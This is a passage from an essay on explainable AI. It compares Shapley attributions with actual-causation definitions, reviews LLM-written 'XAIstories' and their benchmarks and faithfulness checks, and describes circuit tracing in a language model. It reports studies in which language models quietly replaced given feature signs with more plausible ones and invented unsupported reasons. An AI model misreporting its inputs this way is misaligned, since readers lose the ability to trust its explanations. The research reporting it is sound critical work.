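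The car brakes if either sensor reports, so both designs compute the same function from reports to braking, and each sensor gets a Shapley score of 1/2 in both. But in the camera-first design, only the camera caused the braking. This is a case of pre-emption, in which one cause produces the outcome before a second, sufficient cause can act. Since the two designs have the same function but different causes, no method with implementation invariance can always identify the cause of a particular output. An engineer who sees a score of 1/2 for the radar might credit it with a successful stop, although its signal had no effect on the braking.

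Shapley scores can sometimes distinguish the two designs if the engineer asks about a more precise outcome, such as "braking at 50 milliseconds". In the camera-first design, the car is braking at that moment only if the camera reported, so the camera scores 1 and the radar 0. In the simultaneous design, each still scores 1/2. This works when the actual cause is also the faster one, although the engineer has to know which moment to ask about. It fails for a program that reads both signals at the same instant, checks the camera first and skips the radar if the camera has reported. The brakes then come on at the same moment whichever sensor reported, even though the radar's signal has no effect when both report.

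### Actual causes

The simple test for a cause, whether the effect would have happened without it, also gives the same result for both designs. In each, the camera's report or the radar's would have been enough to stop the car, so it would still have braked if one had been missing. By that test, neither report caused the braking.

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a better test in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern simplified it in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015). He begins with a well-known example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, but Suzy's rock gets there first. People call her throw the cause because her rock hit the bottle, even though Billy's would have broken it a moment later.

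Halpern's definition applies to a causal model, which consists of variables and an equation for each variable that depends on others. To ask what would have happened if something had been different, one replaces its equation with a fixed value and works out the rest. An event, or a group of events, is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The event and the outcome both happened.
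2. There is some set of other variables, possibly empty, such that the outcome disappears if one changes the event while holding those variables at the values they actually had.
3. No smaller part of the event meets the first two conditions.

If a cause is a group, Halpern calls each member "part of a cause". The words "actually had" reflect a change he made in 2015. Earlier versions also allowed other variables to take values they never had, which led to some strange results. Suppose A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C shoots a prisoner dead with his own gun. Under the 2001 version, A caused the death by loading the gun, because loading it would have mattered if B had fired and C had not.

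A model of the car with only three variables, one for each report and one for the braking, is the same for both designs, so no definition could distinguish them. The model needs two intermediate variables. "Camera acts" is 1 if the camera's signal applies the brakes, and "radar acts" is 1 if the radar's signal does.

| Variable | Camera-first design | Simultaneous design |
|---|---|---|
| Camera acts | 1 if the camera reports | 1 if the camera reports |
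| Radar acts | 1 if the radar reports and the camera does not act | 1 if the radar reports |
| Car brakes | 1 if the camera or the radar acts | 1 if the camera or the radar acts |
| Actual values when both report | Camera acts 1, radar acts 0, car brakes 1 | Camera acts 1, radar acts 1, car brakes 1 |

In the camera-first design, the camera's report is an actual cause of the car's braking. The report happened, and the car braked. If we change the report to 0 and hold "radar acts" at its actual value of 0, neither signal puts the brakes on, so the car does not brake. The report is a single event, so there is no smaller part to check.

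The radar's report fails the second condition. If it is set to 0, the camera still acts and the car still brakes, even when other variables are held at their actual values. The two reports together meet the first two conditions but fail the third, because the camera's report is enough by itself.

In the simultaneous design, the car still brakes if only the camera's report changes, because the radar also signals it to brake. Holding "radar acts" at its actual value does not change this, since that value is now 1. Likewise, the car still brakes if only the radar's report changes. It does not brake if both reports change to 0, so the pair is the cause and each report is part of it.

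Halpern's definition also applies to a car that brakes only if both sensors report. Removing either report prevents the braking, so each is a cause by itself.

| Design | Shapley scores | Actual cause of the braking |
|---|---|---|
| Camera-first | 1/2 and 1/2 | The camera's report |
| Simultaneous | 1/2 and 1/2 | The two reports as a pair |
| Both reports required | 1/2 and 1/2 | Each report separately |

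In the camera-first design, "camera acts" also meets the three conditions, and the camera's report is one of its causes. The camera reported an obstacle, its signal reached the brakes, and the car braked. This causal chain is a short narrative explanation, which can also include the fact that the radar's signal came too late to matter.

### Who chooses the variables

A weakness of the definition is that what counts as a cause depends on the variables in the model. In Halpern's example, lightning strikes a forest and an arsonist drops a match, and either alone would have started the fire. If the model has variables only for the lightning, the match and the fire, the lightning and the match together are the cause. But one can add a variable that is 1 when there is a match and no lightning, and write that the forest burns if there is lightning or if that variable is 1. The forest burns in the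 same cases as before, but the lightning alone is now the cause.

The same trick works on the simultaneous brakes. An engineer who adds the variable "radar reports and camera does not" gets the equations of the camera-first design, with the camera as the only cause. If she added "camera reports and radar does not" instead, the radar would be the only cause, even though the car is the same in both cases.

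Halpern sees this as a strength of the definition, because a person who includes such a variable shows what she cares about. That is too generous for an investigation of a real car. "Radar acts" stands for something that a recorder on the brake line could detect, while "radar reports and camera does not" only combines two reports. In the simultaneous design, the recorder would show the radar's signal working the brakes. It seems reasonable to require that intermediate variables stand for separately observable events. The definition does not require this, so the person who builds the model has to know the mechanism already. Halpern's earlier paper *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) makes the related point that disputed examples often fit two different stories, and that extra variables show which story one has in mind.

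Applying the definition to a model's inputs is therefore not enough. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) applies the original, more permissive version this way. In its example, a model outputs 1 if 0.4*a* + 0.1*b* + 0.1*c* is at least 0.5, and all three inputs are 1. Each input is an actual cause under this version, although *a* is the only one that would change the output if it alone changed. The Shapley scores, with 0 as the reference, are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, which better convey the difference in importance. For the braking car, a definition that covers only the inputs gives the same answer in both designs.

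Their experiments show that a high score is a poor guide to what would change a decision. On two standard datasets about income and credit, they found more ways to reverse an output by altering features outside the top three than by altering any one of the top three. On hospital data with over 200 features, one method ranked triage information first, another the patient's complaint, and a third demographic details.

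### Associational and causal scores

Attribution can go wrong because the inputs are related to each other. An associational score reflects what one learns about the output from observing an input, while a causal score reflects what would happen to the output if someone set that input. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with a farmer's lawn sprinkler. If the farmer sees that the sprinkler has been on for ten minutes, he learns something about the time of year and therefore about rain, but he learns nothing about either by turning it on himself. The probability that the pavement is slippery therefore differs between the two cases.

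*Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions* (Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim, 2025) calculates associational and causal scores for a business that sells ice cream. Shark attacks and ice cream sales are both high in half of all months and both low in the rest, and profit depends only on sales. In a month when all three are high, observing the shark attacks before the sales raises the expected profit from 1/2 to 1, while observing them after the sales adds nothing. The associational Shapley score for shark attacks is the average of these two increases, 1/4. Their causal score is 0, because changing the number of attacks would not affect profit.

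Lee and colleagues trained two image classifiers on coloured digits whose hue was correlated with the number shown. One classifier saw the images only in greyscale, so it could not use hue. The associational scores for the two classifiers were identical. The score for hue based on interventions was correctly 0 for the greyscale classifier, but for the other classifier it was not 0 even on images of the digit zero, which were all white. The researchers therefore propose "counterfactual Shapley values", which take account of what happened in the particular case. For the white images, the range of possible counterfactual Shapley values for hue included 0.

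They adopt Lewis's causal-history view of explanation, so their aim is close to that of a narrative explanation. But computing their scores requires a lot of knowledge. They prove that, for binary variables, observational data alone provide no information about a counterfactual Shapley value. And if the two sensor reports are the only explanatory variables, the scores are still the same for both brake designs, because both designs respond identically to every change in the reports.

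A causal score can describe the algorithm or the world, and it should be clear which. Some researchers defend marginal scores as causal facts about the algorithm, because a programmer can change the debt figure in a loan formula without changing anything else. In the world, however, changing one feature often changes others. Sarpong and Commey warn that most attribution methods support causal conclusions only under assumptions about how the data arose, and that users rarely state those assumptions.

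### Scores on causal graphs

Defenders of attribution have tried to include causal relations among the inputs. In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) redefine *v*(*S*) in Shapley's formula as the average output when someone sets the inputs in *S* to their actual values and lets the remaining inputs respond. An input can then get credit for both its direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through other inputs.

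Their example is bicycle rental, where the season affects the temperature and the temperature affects demand. Suppose a model ignores the season and predicts 100 more rentals for each degree. The average temperature is 17 degrees, but 9 is normal for December and 15 for October. On a 13-degree day in either month, the model predicts 400 fewer rentals than average. (These figures are invented.) Setting the season to December first lowers the expected temperature by 8 degrees and the prediction by 800. Setting the actual temperature then raises the prediction by 400. If the temperature is set first, the prediction falls by 400, and setting the season then changes nothing.

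| Score | December: season | December: temperature | October: season | October: temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | −400 | 0 | −400 |
| Causal, average of both orders | −400 | 0 | −100 | −300 |
| Causal, season always first | −800 | +400 | −200 | −200 |

Heskes and colleagues compared marginal and causal scores for a model that predicted bike rentals in Washington, D.C. The temperature was about 13 degrees on both 10 October and 3 December 2012, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. The marginal scores attributed both predictions almost entirely to temperature, so they don't show that 13 degrees is cool for October and mild for December. The causal scores also gave weight to season and differed between the two days.

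Calculating causal Shapley values requires at least a partial causal order of the inputs. For correlated inputs at the same level, it also requires knowing whether they affect each other or share a hidden cause. The values depend only on the function the model computes and how the inputs behave, not on what happens inside the model, so they cannot distinguish the two brake designs if the sensors are the same.

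Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2020), in *Shapley Flow*, go further and assign credit to the links between variables. Their method treats each link as a channel that carries a change from one variable to the next, and averages over the orders in which the changes could travel. They applied it to a model that predicts survival from the health records of 9,932 people. For one person, age scored 0.1 under the ordinary Shapley method and 0.16 under a method that counts indirect effects. Shapley Flow showed that some of age's influence passed through blood pressure. It needs a complete causal graph, and Wang and colleagues admit that the one they drew for these data was oversimplified.

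Shapley Flow can include the intermediate variables of the braking car. With both sensors silent as the baseline, it gives these scores:

| Link | Camera-first design | Simultaneous design |
|---|---|---|
| Camera reports → camera acts | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Radar reports → radar acts | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Camera acts → radar acts | −1/4 | No such link |
| Camera acts → car brakes | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Radar acts → car brakes | 1/4 | 1/2 |

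The designs now look different, which is progress, but the two reports still get 1/2 each. Wang and colleagues intended this: they require that opening up a model not change the credit of anything upstream. The radar also gets 1/4 for acting on the brakes, which it never did in the camera-first design. The −1/4 comes from one of four possible sequences, and that sequence did not happen on the road. In it, the radar's signal puts the brakes on, the camera's signal cancels it, and the brakes go off for a moment until the camera's signal reaches them.

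A graph with scores on its links shows the routes by which inputs can affect an output, but not the chain of events that produced a particular output, because the scores are averaged over different sequences. If the calculation includes only the sequences in which the camera's signal travels first, it gives the camera 1 and the radar 0. That is correct for the camera-first design but wrong for the simultaneous design, where neither signal came first. Someone therefore has to find out from a record or the wiring which sequence occurred, and can then give the narrative without the scores.

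### Comparing many cases

The better defence of attribution is that people often have thousands of outputs to compare and no time to trace each one. Suppose a fleet of cars brakes 1,000 times. The camera and radar both report in 900 of these cases, only the camera in 80 and only the radar in 20. A sensor scores 1 when it reports alone and 0.5 when both report, so the camera's average is (450 + 80) / 1,000 = 0.53 and the radar's is 0.47.

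A program can calculate these averages for every car every day, and they are easy to compare. If the camera's average fell to 0.30 after a software update, an engineer would know that the pattern of reports had changed, without reading a thousand logs. To find out why, she would have to trace what happened in some of the brakings. The averages don't measure how many brakings each sensor caused, which in the camera-first design was 980 for the camera and 20 for the radar. They also don't measure how many of these stops the fleet would lose without a sensor, which is 80 without the camera and 20 without the radar.

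## Stories written from feature scores

Engineers are used to reading feature scores, but most loan applicants and bank clerks are not. Some researchers therefore use a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, to turn the scores into prose. In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (2023), Martens, Hinns and colleagues called these texts "XAIstories" and tested them on lay people and data scientists.

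### How a program writes one

To explain a loan decision, Martens and colleagues start with a trained model and its prediction for one applicant. SHAP, a widely used program that estimates Shapley values, gives each of the applicant's features a score. The researchers put these scores into a prompt for the language model GPT-4, along with the value of each feature, a description of the data, a short account of how SHAP works, and the prediction. They ask GPT-4 for a plausible, fluent story about why the trained model could have made this prediction. The story should have at most eight sentences, cover only the features with the largest scores, and end with a summary.

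GPT-4 has no access to what happened inside the model it is explaining. Anything in the story that does not come from the prompt comes from GPT-4's general knowledge or is wrong. One published story is about an unemployed 27-year-old man who wanted to borrow 750 Deutsche Marks. In the story he lives in his own house, but the data list him as a renter.

Martens and colleagues also wrote stories about images that a model had misclassified. Instead of scores, they used a counterfactual, which a program found by blurring one part of the picture at a time until the model's answer changed. The model had labelled one lighthouse a missile, and its answer changed when the program blurred a cloud. GPT-4 suggested that the cloud might resemble the trail of a missile launch. The blurring shows that the answer depended on the cloud, but GPT-4's explanation of why is a guess.

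In *From Feature Importance to Natural Language Explanations Using LLMs with RAG*, Tekkesinoglu and Kunze (2024) also gave a language model the results of removing objects from a picture. Removing the cars, for instance, lowered the probability of the label "parking lot" from 52% to 17%. An explanation that reports this drop contains a tested causal claim.

### Whether readers understand more

In a survey, 66 lay people found the stories convincing in 93.2% of cases, and 36 data scientists did so in 77.8%. Only 38.9% of the data scientists felt the stories made them more confident in their own understanding, but 83.3% said they were likely to use them for a general audience. Five objected that the stories made assumptions, and one commented that a story was "postulating beyond the facts".

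The image study suggests that a story can convince people without much information behind it. Martens and colleagues asked 82 people to write their own explanation of each mistake and then compare it with GPT-4's. In 75.4% of cases, people found GPT-4's version at least as convincing as their own. The figure was still 66.8% when GPT-4 had no counterfactual, and so no evidence about what had misled the model.

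A fourth survey tested comprehension. Its 68 respondents played the part of bank employees and answered each of four questions twice, once with a story and once with a chart of the SHAP scores.

| Task | Correct with story | Correct with chart |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the best one-sentence summary of why the applicant got this rating | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| Say how a change in two features would affect the decision | 64.7% | 48.5% |
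| Pick the statement that matches the story or chart | 67.6% | 61.7% |
| Decide on the loan (counted as correct if it matched the model's decision) | 44.1% | 44.1% |

Only the first two differences were statistically significant. The first is weaker evidence because GPT-4 had been prompted to end each story with a summary, so respondents could read one as they answered. The second is stronger because people had to work out how the model would behave in a new case. Respondents took about 11% longer to answer with the stories.

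In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people seven charts and images that explained a model, with and without a text by the newer language model GPT-5.6 Sol. On a five-point scale, agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 with the text, and trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. People who seldom used such charts gained the most. But participants were rating their own understanding. The texts also included information that could raise trust by itself, because the researchers prompted GPT-5.6 Sol to mention any known improvements in accuracy. For example, participants read in a text about faulty circuit boards that heatmaps had helped inspectors find 93% of defects instead of 82%.

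In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) found no clear gain in accuracy from adding a text. Their model predicted a household's weekly electricity use, and readers judged how far off each prediction was. All readers saw the inputs, the SHAP scores and the model's usual error. They were right 45.0% of the time without a text, 47.9% with a text about the right week and 45.8% with a text about a different week. These differences could easily be due to chance. Readers' average confidence, on a five-point scale, was 3.81 without a text, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the wrong one.

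In this experiment, two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, wrote the texts and also served as the readers. A language model can read a table of scores as easily as a paragraph, so it has less to gain from prose than a person does. The result therefore casts little doubt on the comprehension survey, but it is a reason not to treat a reader's confidence as evidence that a text helped.

### Four properties of a narrative

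By 2026 the question had shifted from whether to put scores into prose to what kind of prose to use. Cedro and Martens distinguish an "XAI Description", which lists features and their scores in sentences, from an "XAI Narrative", which connects them. They complain that descriptions report what influenced a prediction but not why it occurred, and they want narratives to have four properties:

1. Continuous structure, with a beginning, a middle and an end, and connecting words between the sentences.
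2. Cause-effect mechanisms, which the text should state explicitly.
3. Linguistic fluency, without repetitive, list-like phrasing.
4. Lexical diversity, meaning a varied vocabulary with plenty of active verbs.

To measure these properties automatically, they rely mainly on perplexity, which shows how hard a text is for a language model to predict. The language model goes through the text and gives each word a probability based on the words before it. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which are words or parts of words.) If the *N* words have the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

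perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*)

If every word had a probability of 1/10, the perplexity would be 10. Predictable text, including repetitive text, has a low perplexity, so perplexity alone is a poor measure of quality.

Cedro and Martens reasoned that shuffling the sentences should do more damage to a narrative than to a list. Their continuous structure rate is the relative rise in perplexity:

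continuous structure rate = (perplexity when shuffled − perplexity in order) / perplexity in order

Cedro and Martens try this on two texts about the same credit applicant, a narrative and a description. Shuffling raises the narrative's perplexity from 15.10 to 22.89, a relative increase of 0.52, and the description's from 4.65 to 6.49, a relative increase of 0.40. The gap between the two increases is small partly because the description's perplexity starts so low, and Cedro and Martens note that relative changes make template-based texts look better than they are.

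They propose six more measures. One divides the squared share of distinct word pairs by the natural logarithm of the perplexity. The other five measure how quickly perplexity falls through the text, adjusted for the share of distinct word pairs, distinct words, verbs, connecting words or causal markers such as "because" and "therefore".

To show that a text can easily score well on older measures without explaining anything, Cedro and Martens wrote one with sentences such as "the outcome is what it is, because the model made a prediction". It did about as well as their narrative on vocabulary, verbs and connecting words. They don't report its scores on their new measures, but some can be worked out from their figures. The share of distinct word pairs is 0.94 in the empty text and 0.92 in the narrative, and the perplexities are 17.37 and 15.10. On the measure that combines the two, both texts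 score 0.31. Another measure counts causal markers such as "because" without checking whether a cause follows, and the empty text has seven of the listed markers in 64 words, while the narrative has three in 117.

### The benchmark

Cedro and Martens compared seven ways of writing explanations, using 30 cases from each of six datasets about reoffending, credit, strokes, diabetes, football and school results. Two methods fill in fixed templates and five use the language model GPT-4.1. XAIstories had the best average ranks, both with and without the four properties added to its prompt as rules. Adding the rules made no significant difference to XAIstories, whose prompt already asked for a story.

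The new measures may separate templates from stories less well than the first comparison suggests. XAIstories scored significantly better than a template system called TalkToModel on five of the seven measures. But TalkToModel puts everything into one long sentence, so most of the measures cannot be calculated for it, and Cedro and Martens gave it the lowest rank wherever a score was missing. When they split much the same template into separate sentences, XAIstories was significantly better on only one measure, though with six datasets the test could detect only large differences. On the reoffending data, the split template had a slightly higher continuous structure rate than XAIstories, 0.15 against 0.13.

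No people took part in the benchmark, so it can't show whether readers understand more when the score is higher. The user studies don't show this either. Martens and colleagues compared stories with charts, and Truss and colleagues compared charts with and without text, so a plain description in good prose might have helped people just as much as a story.

### An order that the computation does not have

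Cedro and Martens's two texts about the 22-year-old credit applicant are based on the same five scores. Positive scores count towards bad credit risk and negative ones towards good risk. The scores are +0.13 for the amount she asked for, −0.12 for her age, −0.04 for her housing, −0.03 for the purpose of the loan and −0.03 for her sex. The model predicts that she is a good risk.

In the narrative, the model "starts by looking at" the amount, which pushes the decision towards bad risk. Her age then "pulls the assessment back", and her status as a renter, "building on that shift", reduces the concern further. The narrative reads as if the decision was in doubt until her age turned it in her favour.

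But the scores add up to −0.09 in any order. The table gives the running total in the order of the narrative and in reverse.

| Step | Narrative order | Running total | Reverse order | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amount, +0.13 | 0.13 | Sex, −0.03 | −0.03 |
| 2 | Age, −0.12 | 0.01 | Purpose, −0.03 | −0.06 |
| 3 | Housing, −0.04 | −0.03 | Housing, −0.04 | −0.10 |
| 4 | Purpose, −0.03 | −0.06 | Age, −0.12 | −0.22 |
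| 5 | Sex, −0.03 | −0.09 | Amount, +0.13 | −0.09 |

If the order is reversed, the applicant looks like a good risk from the start, and the large amount is a late setback that changes nothing. Neither version describes what the model did. The narrative mentions the amount first because it has the largest score and the XAIstories prompt specifies that order.

The models in the benchmark were random forests. A random forest combines the results of many decision trees, each of which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the applicant's data. The trees generally apply different tests in different orders, so no feature comes first in the forest as a whole. The effect of her housing doesn't build on the effect of her age either, because each score is already an average over all the orders in which the features could be added.

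The text is still a feature attribution in prose. Cedro and Martens quote Salmon's requirement that a narrative involve events causally relevant to the outcome, but their example recounts no events. It does claim that each feature pushes the prediction one way or the other, and these causal claims are as accurate as the scores they are based on. The example adds only a false sequence to those scores.

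The continuous structure rate makes this worse. Phrases such as "against this starting point" and "building on that shift" make no sense once someone shuffles the sentences, so they probably help raise the rate. A writer who wants a high score has a reason to add more of them.

A text that someone reads to the end may do more good than a chart that she gives up on, and the comprehension survey supports this. But the phrase "starts by looking at" can mislead, even though people do talk about calculations this way. An applicant could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the model checks the amount before anything else, and that a smaller loan would have spared her the rest of the assessment.

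The invented sequence is also easy to avoid. One could write: "The amount she asked for counted against her. Her age made up for nearly all of that, and her housing, the purpose of the loan and her sex also counted in her favour." This is readable, it isn't a list, and it makes no claim about what came first. There is no good reason to prefer the version with the invented sequence unless a study shows that people understand it better.

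### Checking a story against the scores

A story can also misrepresent the scores. In another text about the same applicant, the language model wrote that the amount "may signal confidence in repayment ability", although the amount's score counted towards bad risk.

In *How good is my story?*, Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) built a program to catch such errors. A second language model reads the story and extracts each feature's rank in importance, the direction of its effect, and its value. The program then compares these with the table of scores and calculates the share of correct entries of each kind. The researchers call these shares rank, sign and value agreement. If a story covers four features and swaps the second and third, for example, its rank agreement is 0.5.

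The check flagged all 60 stories that the researchers had based on scrambled scores. It also flagged 8 of 60 stories written by people, 7 of which contained a mistake or an ambiguity. In ordinary use, the four language models got the signs right at least 96% of the time. Ranks were harder, and the weakest model got about 82% of them right, compared with about 95% for the human writers.

In one test, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues reversed the signs of the scores before giving the table to language models, so that scoring goals, for instance, appeared to hurt a football team's chances of an award. Depending on the language model, between 15% and 31% of the signs in the stories were the original, sensible ones, though the researchers had expected about 4%. The language models had apparently replaced claims they were given with more plausible ones. This is a serious fault in an explanation, because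 if a lender's model had learned something absurd from bad data, readers of the story might not see it. Comparing the story with the table would still reveal the change.

*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) uses the check to correct stories automatically. One program compares the story with the scores and reports errors, and a language model rewrites the text, for up to three rounds. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number of stories with errors fell from 30 out of 100 to 3. Some versions of the system added a program that gave the model feedback on how to smooth transitions and improve flow. With this addition, rank accuracy fell on four of the five datasets.

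*Enhancing XAI Narratives through Multi-Narrative Refinement and Knowledge Distillation* (Giorgi, Silvestri and colleagues, 2025) describes a different approach for texts based on counterfactuals. A small language model writes three drafts, and a second one compares them and merges them into a final version. Both are trained on a larger model's outputs. The language model also has to supply a structured list of the changed features with its text, and a program reads this list to check the result. This is convenient, but the prose could be wrong even when the list is right.

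All of these checks compare a text with the scores or the counterfactual behind it. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues state that they assume the scores are correct. Cedro and Martens's credit narrative would get full marks because it covers the features in order of importance, with the right directions and values. The check treats the order of mention as a ranking and can't detect that the text also presents it as a sequence of events. A text that traced what a model actually did, in the order it happened, might even get a lower mark.

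Checking a story against the table of feature scores also misses invented reasons. The prompts ask the language model to suggest why a feature might have counted as it did, and the table contains nothing to compare these suggestions with. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried perplexity instead, expecting unreasonable statements to be harder to predict. This worked for 42 of 47 statements that they had made unreasonable by hand. It did not work reliably for the stories with reversed signs, because the language models had generated plausible reasons for the wrong claims. Even a sensible reason may have nothing to do with the model being explained.

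Finally, the checks cannot detect errors in the model's input. Lukassen and colleagues tested whether readers can spot predictions based on such errors. They altered the household's past electricity use, making it too low in the cold season and too high in the warm season, and ran the model on the false figures. The scores and the texts matched these figures, so a check against the scores would have found nothing wrong. The readers, again language models, judged whether each prediction was reliable. They recognised 30% of the bad predictions without a text and only 15% with one. A text about the woman with the merged credit file could likewise pass every check and make her false debt sound like a good reason to refuse her.

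## Causal chains inside a single computation

A story written from feature scores leaves out what happened inside the model between the input and the output. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) sets out what a causal account of this process would need. It bases its scheme on psychological research into how people explain behaviour, because readers tend to fill gaps in an explanation with guesses.

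The scheme centres on the internal representation, the state inside a model that stands for something in its input. Something in the context causes this representation, which then affects the outcome. Jacovi and colleagues call such a cause a "representation cause". An "external cause" affects the outcome without changing the representation. In their human example, a man robs a bank because he needs money to treat an illness. The illness is a representation cause, because without it he would not have needed the money. A faulty alarm is an external cause, because it helped him succeed but played no part in his wanting to rob the bank.

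### The car with the dirty camera

Jacovi and colleagues apply the scheme to a hypothetical self-driving car:

1. Debris covers the car's camera.
2. The software identifies a 20 km/h speed sign as a 50 km/h sign.
3. The car drives at 50 km/h.
4. A bump that the car could not detect throws it off the road, and it can no longer steer.
5. The car hits a wall.

The debris is a representation cause and the bump is an external one. Contrast cases show the difference:

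| Change | Limit according to the software | Speed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 km/h | 50 km/h | The car hits the wall. |
| Clean camera | 20 km/h | 20 km/h | No accident |
| No bump | 50 km/h | 50 km/h | No accident |

Removing either the debris or the bump prevents the accident, so both pass the simple counterfactual test. But only removing the debris from the camera changes the speed limit the software detects. If the road authority removed the bump instead, the car would still drive at 50 km/h past the next 20 km/h sign.

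An engineer could also leave the debris and the bump where they are and change the limit in the software from 50 to 20 by hand. If the car then stayed on the road, she would know that the debris had made it leave the road by causing the software to misidentify the sign, and not in some other way, such as by hiding the edge of the road.

A contrast case can also be a real event, which Jacovi and colleagues call "bifactual". In their example, the same car drove down the same road a week earlier with a clean camera, at 20 km/h, and nothing happened. A bifactual case is easier to obtain than a counterfactual one, but it is weaker evidence. If the bump appeared only this week, the earlier drive doesn't show that the camera made the difference.

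### The missing link in common methods

Jacovi and colleagues then examined several kinds of explanation method and found at least one link missing from each.

Feature attribution identifies which parts of an input influenced a model, but not how the model represented them. Suppose a model classifies the restaurant review "Best Mexican I've ever had!" as positive, and an attribution method marks the word "Mexican" as important. A reader may assume that the model treats the word as a nationality, and that "Best Indian" would have changed the result. Or she may assume that the model treats it as a kind of food, and that the relevant comparison is "Best fish". The attribution score fits both readings, and if she picks the wrong one, she will make wrong predictions about other reviews.

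Other methods look for the training examples that most influenced an output. Influence functions estimate how the model's error on the present case would change if one example had been left out of the training data. Suppose a model labels a picture of a cat as a carnivore, and the method returns a training picture of a tiger. The model may have learned that members of the cat family eat meat, or that striped animals do. If the same model labels a lion as a non-carnivore and the method returns the same tiger, a reader could instead treat the tiger as a contrast and ask why the model got the tiger right and the lion wrong. The method does not show how the model represents the connection between the two pictures.

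Concept methods have the opposite gap. They test whether a model's internal state contains a concept people recognise, such as whiskers, but they do not show what caused it. When a picture of a cat activates the whiskers concept, the model may have mistaken long blades of grass in the background for whiskers, although most people will assume the cat's whiskers activated it. The model would then make the same mistake with a picture of grass and no cat. Some of these methods also do not show whether the concept affects the decision. A probe, a small program that detects a concept in a model's internal state, can find the whiskers concept even if the model does not use it in its decision. Later methods remove the concept and check whether the decision changes.

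None of these methods covers external causes, because they examine only the software. They would never find the bump in the road.

This diagnosis is convincing, but Jacovi and colleagues' standard for a successful explanation is too weak for finding causes. They consider an explanation successful if the reader's picture of the system is coherent, meaning that a sufficient search turns up no behaviour that contradicts it. Faithfulness helps but is not necessary. In the case of the car whose camera signal reaches the brakes before the radar's, an engineer might believe that the radar stops the car whenever both sensors report. She would be wrong, but because the car brakes if either sensor reports, no combination of reports and braking would contradict her. Correcting her requires looking at the steps between the sensor reports and the braking.

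### How researchers trace the steps

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a method for tracing causal chains inside a single computation of a language model.

To predict the next token, a language model passes the text through a series of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information between token positions, and units called neurons process the information at each position. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for the neurons, made of units that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas. They call these units "features", which here means something inside the model, not an input such as income or debt. Only a small share of these features are active on any one text.

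From the active features they draw an "attribution graph" for one prompt and one output. Each link has a strength:

strength of the link from *s* to *t* = (activity of *s*) × (weight from *s* to *t*)

The strengths of all the links into a feature add up to its total input, and the feature becomes active if the total exceeds its threshold. In an invented example, a feature that favours the word "Austin" has a threshold of 1.5. A "Texas" feature with an activity of 4 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 2. A feature for naming a capital, with an activity of 3 and a weight of 0.4, contributes 1.2. Everything else contributes −0.2. The total is 3, so the "Austin" feature becomes active. Without the "Texas" feature, and with the rest unchanged, the total would be 1 and the "Austin" feature would stay inactive.

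These strengths are also scores, but they describe one actual run rather than an average over imaginary orders. When both of the braking car's sensors report in the camera-first design, "radar acts" is 0, so its link to the brakes has a strength of 0. In the simultaneous design, both signals' links to the brakes have strengths above 0. Shapley Flow gave the radar a share of the credit in both designs.

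The graph describes the substitute, though, and the original model may work differently. Ameisen and colleagues' largest substitute for a small 18-layer model agreed with the original on the most likely next token only half the time, on prompts that left out the easiest predictions. When they study a particular prompt, they add correction terms that make the outputs match exactly, but they point out that the same output does not guarantee the same mechanism. They therefore treat the graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing the activity inside the original model.

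### From Dallas to Austin

In the companion study, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model released in October 2024. They gave it the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued correctly with "Austin". It might have worked out the state first, or it might simply have memorised a similar sentence. The graph suggests these steps:

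1. The word "Dallas" activates features for Dallas, and these activate features for Texas.
2. The word "capital" activates features for capitals, and these activate features that favour naming a capital.
3. The Texas features and the features for naming a capital together activate features that favour the word "Austin".
4. The model outputs "Austin".

Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed one group of features at a time in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly changed the features for naming a capital, and the model named capitals of other states. Suppressing the features for capitals weakened the features for naming a capital but hardly changed the Texas features. When the researchers suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model continued with words that were not capitals.

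In the most informative test, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California features, which they had identified from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". The prompt still contained the word "Dallas", so the change must have come from the intermediate step. The engineer would run the same test on the car by overwriting the speed limit. The test also answers the contrastive question of why the model originally said "Austin" rather than "Sacramento", which is that it represented the state as Texas rather than California.

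Besides the four steps, the graph has a direct link from the Dallas features to "Austin", so a memorised shortcut worked alongside the two-step route. The swap shows that the intermediate step can override the shortcut, but not that the shortcut would have failed on its own, because Lindsey and colleagues weakened Texas and added a rival at the same time. In the suppression tests, they set features to a negative multiple of their original activity, which may have larger effects than switching them off.

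### How many cases the graphs account for

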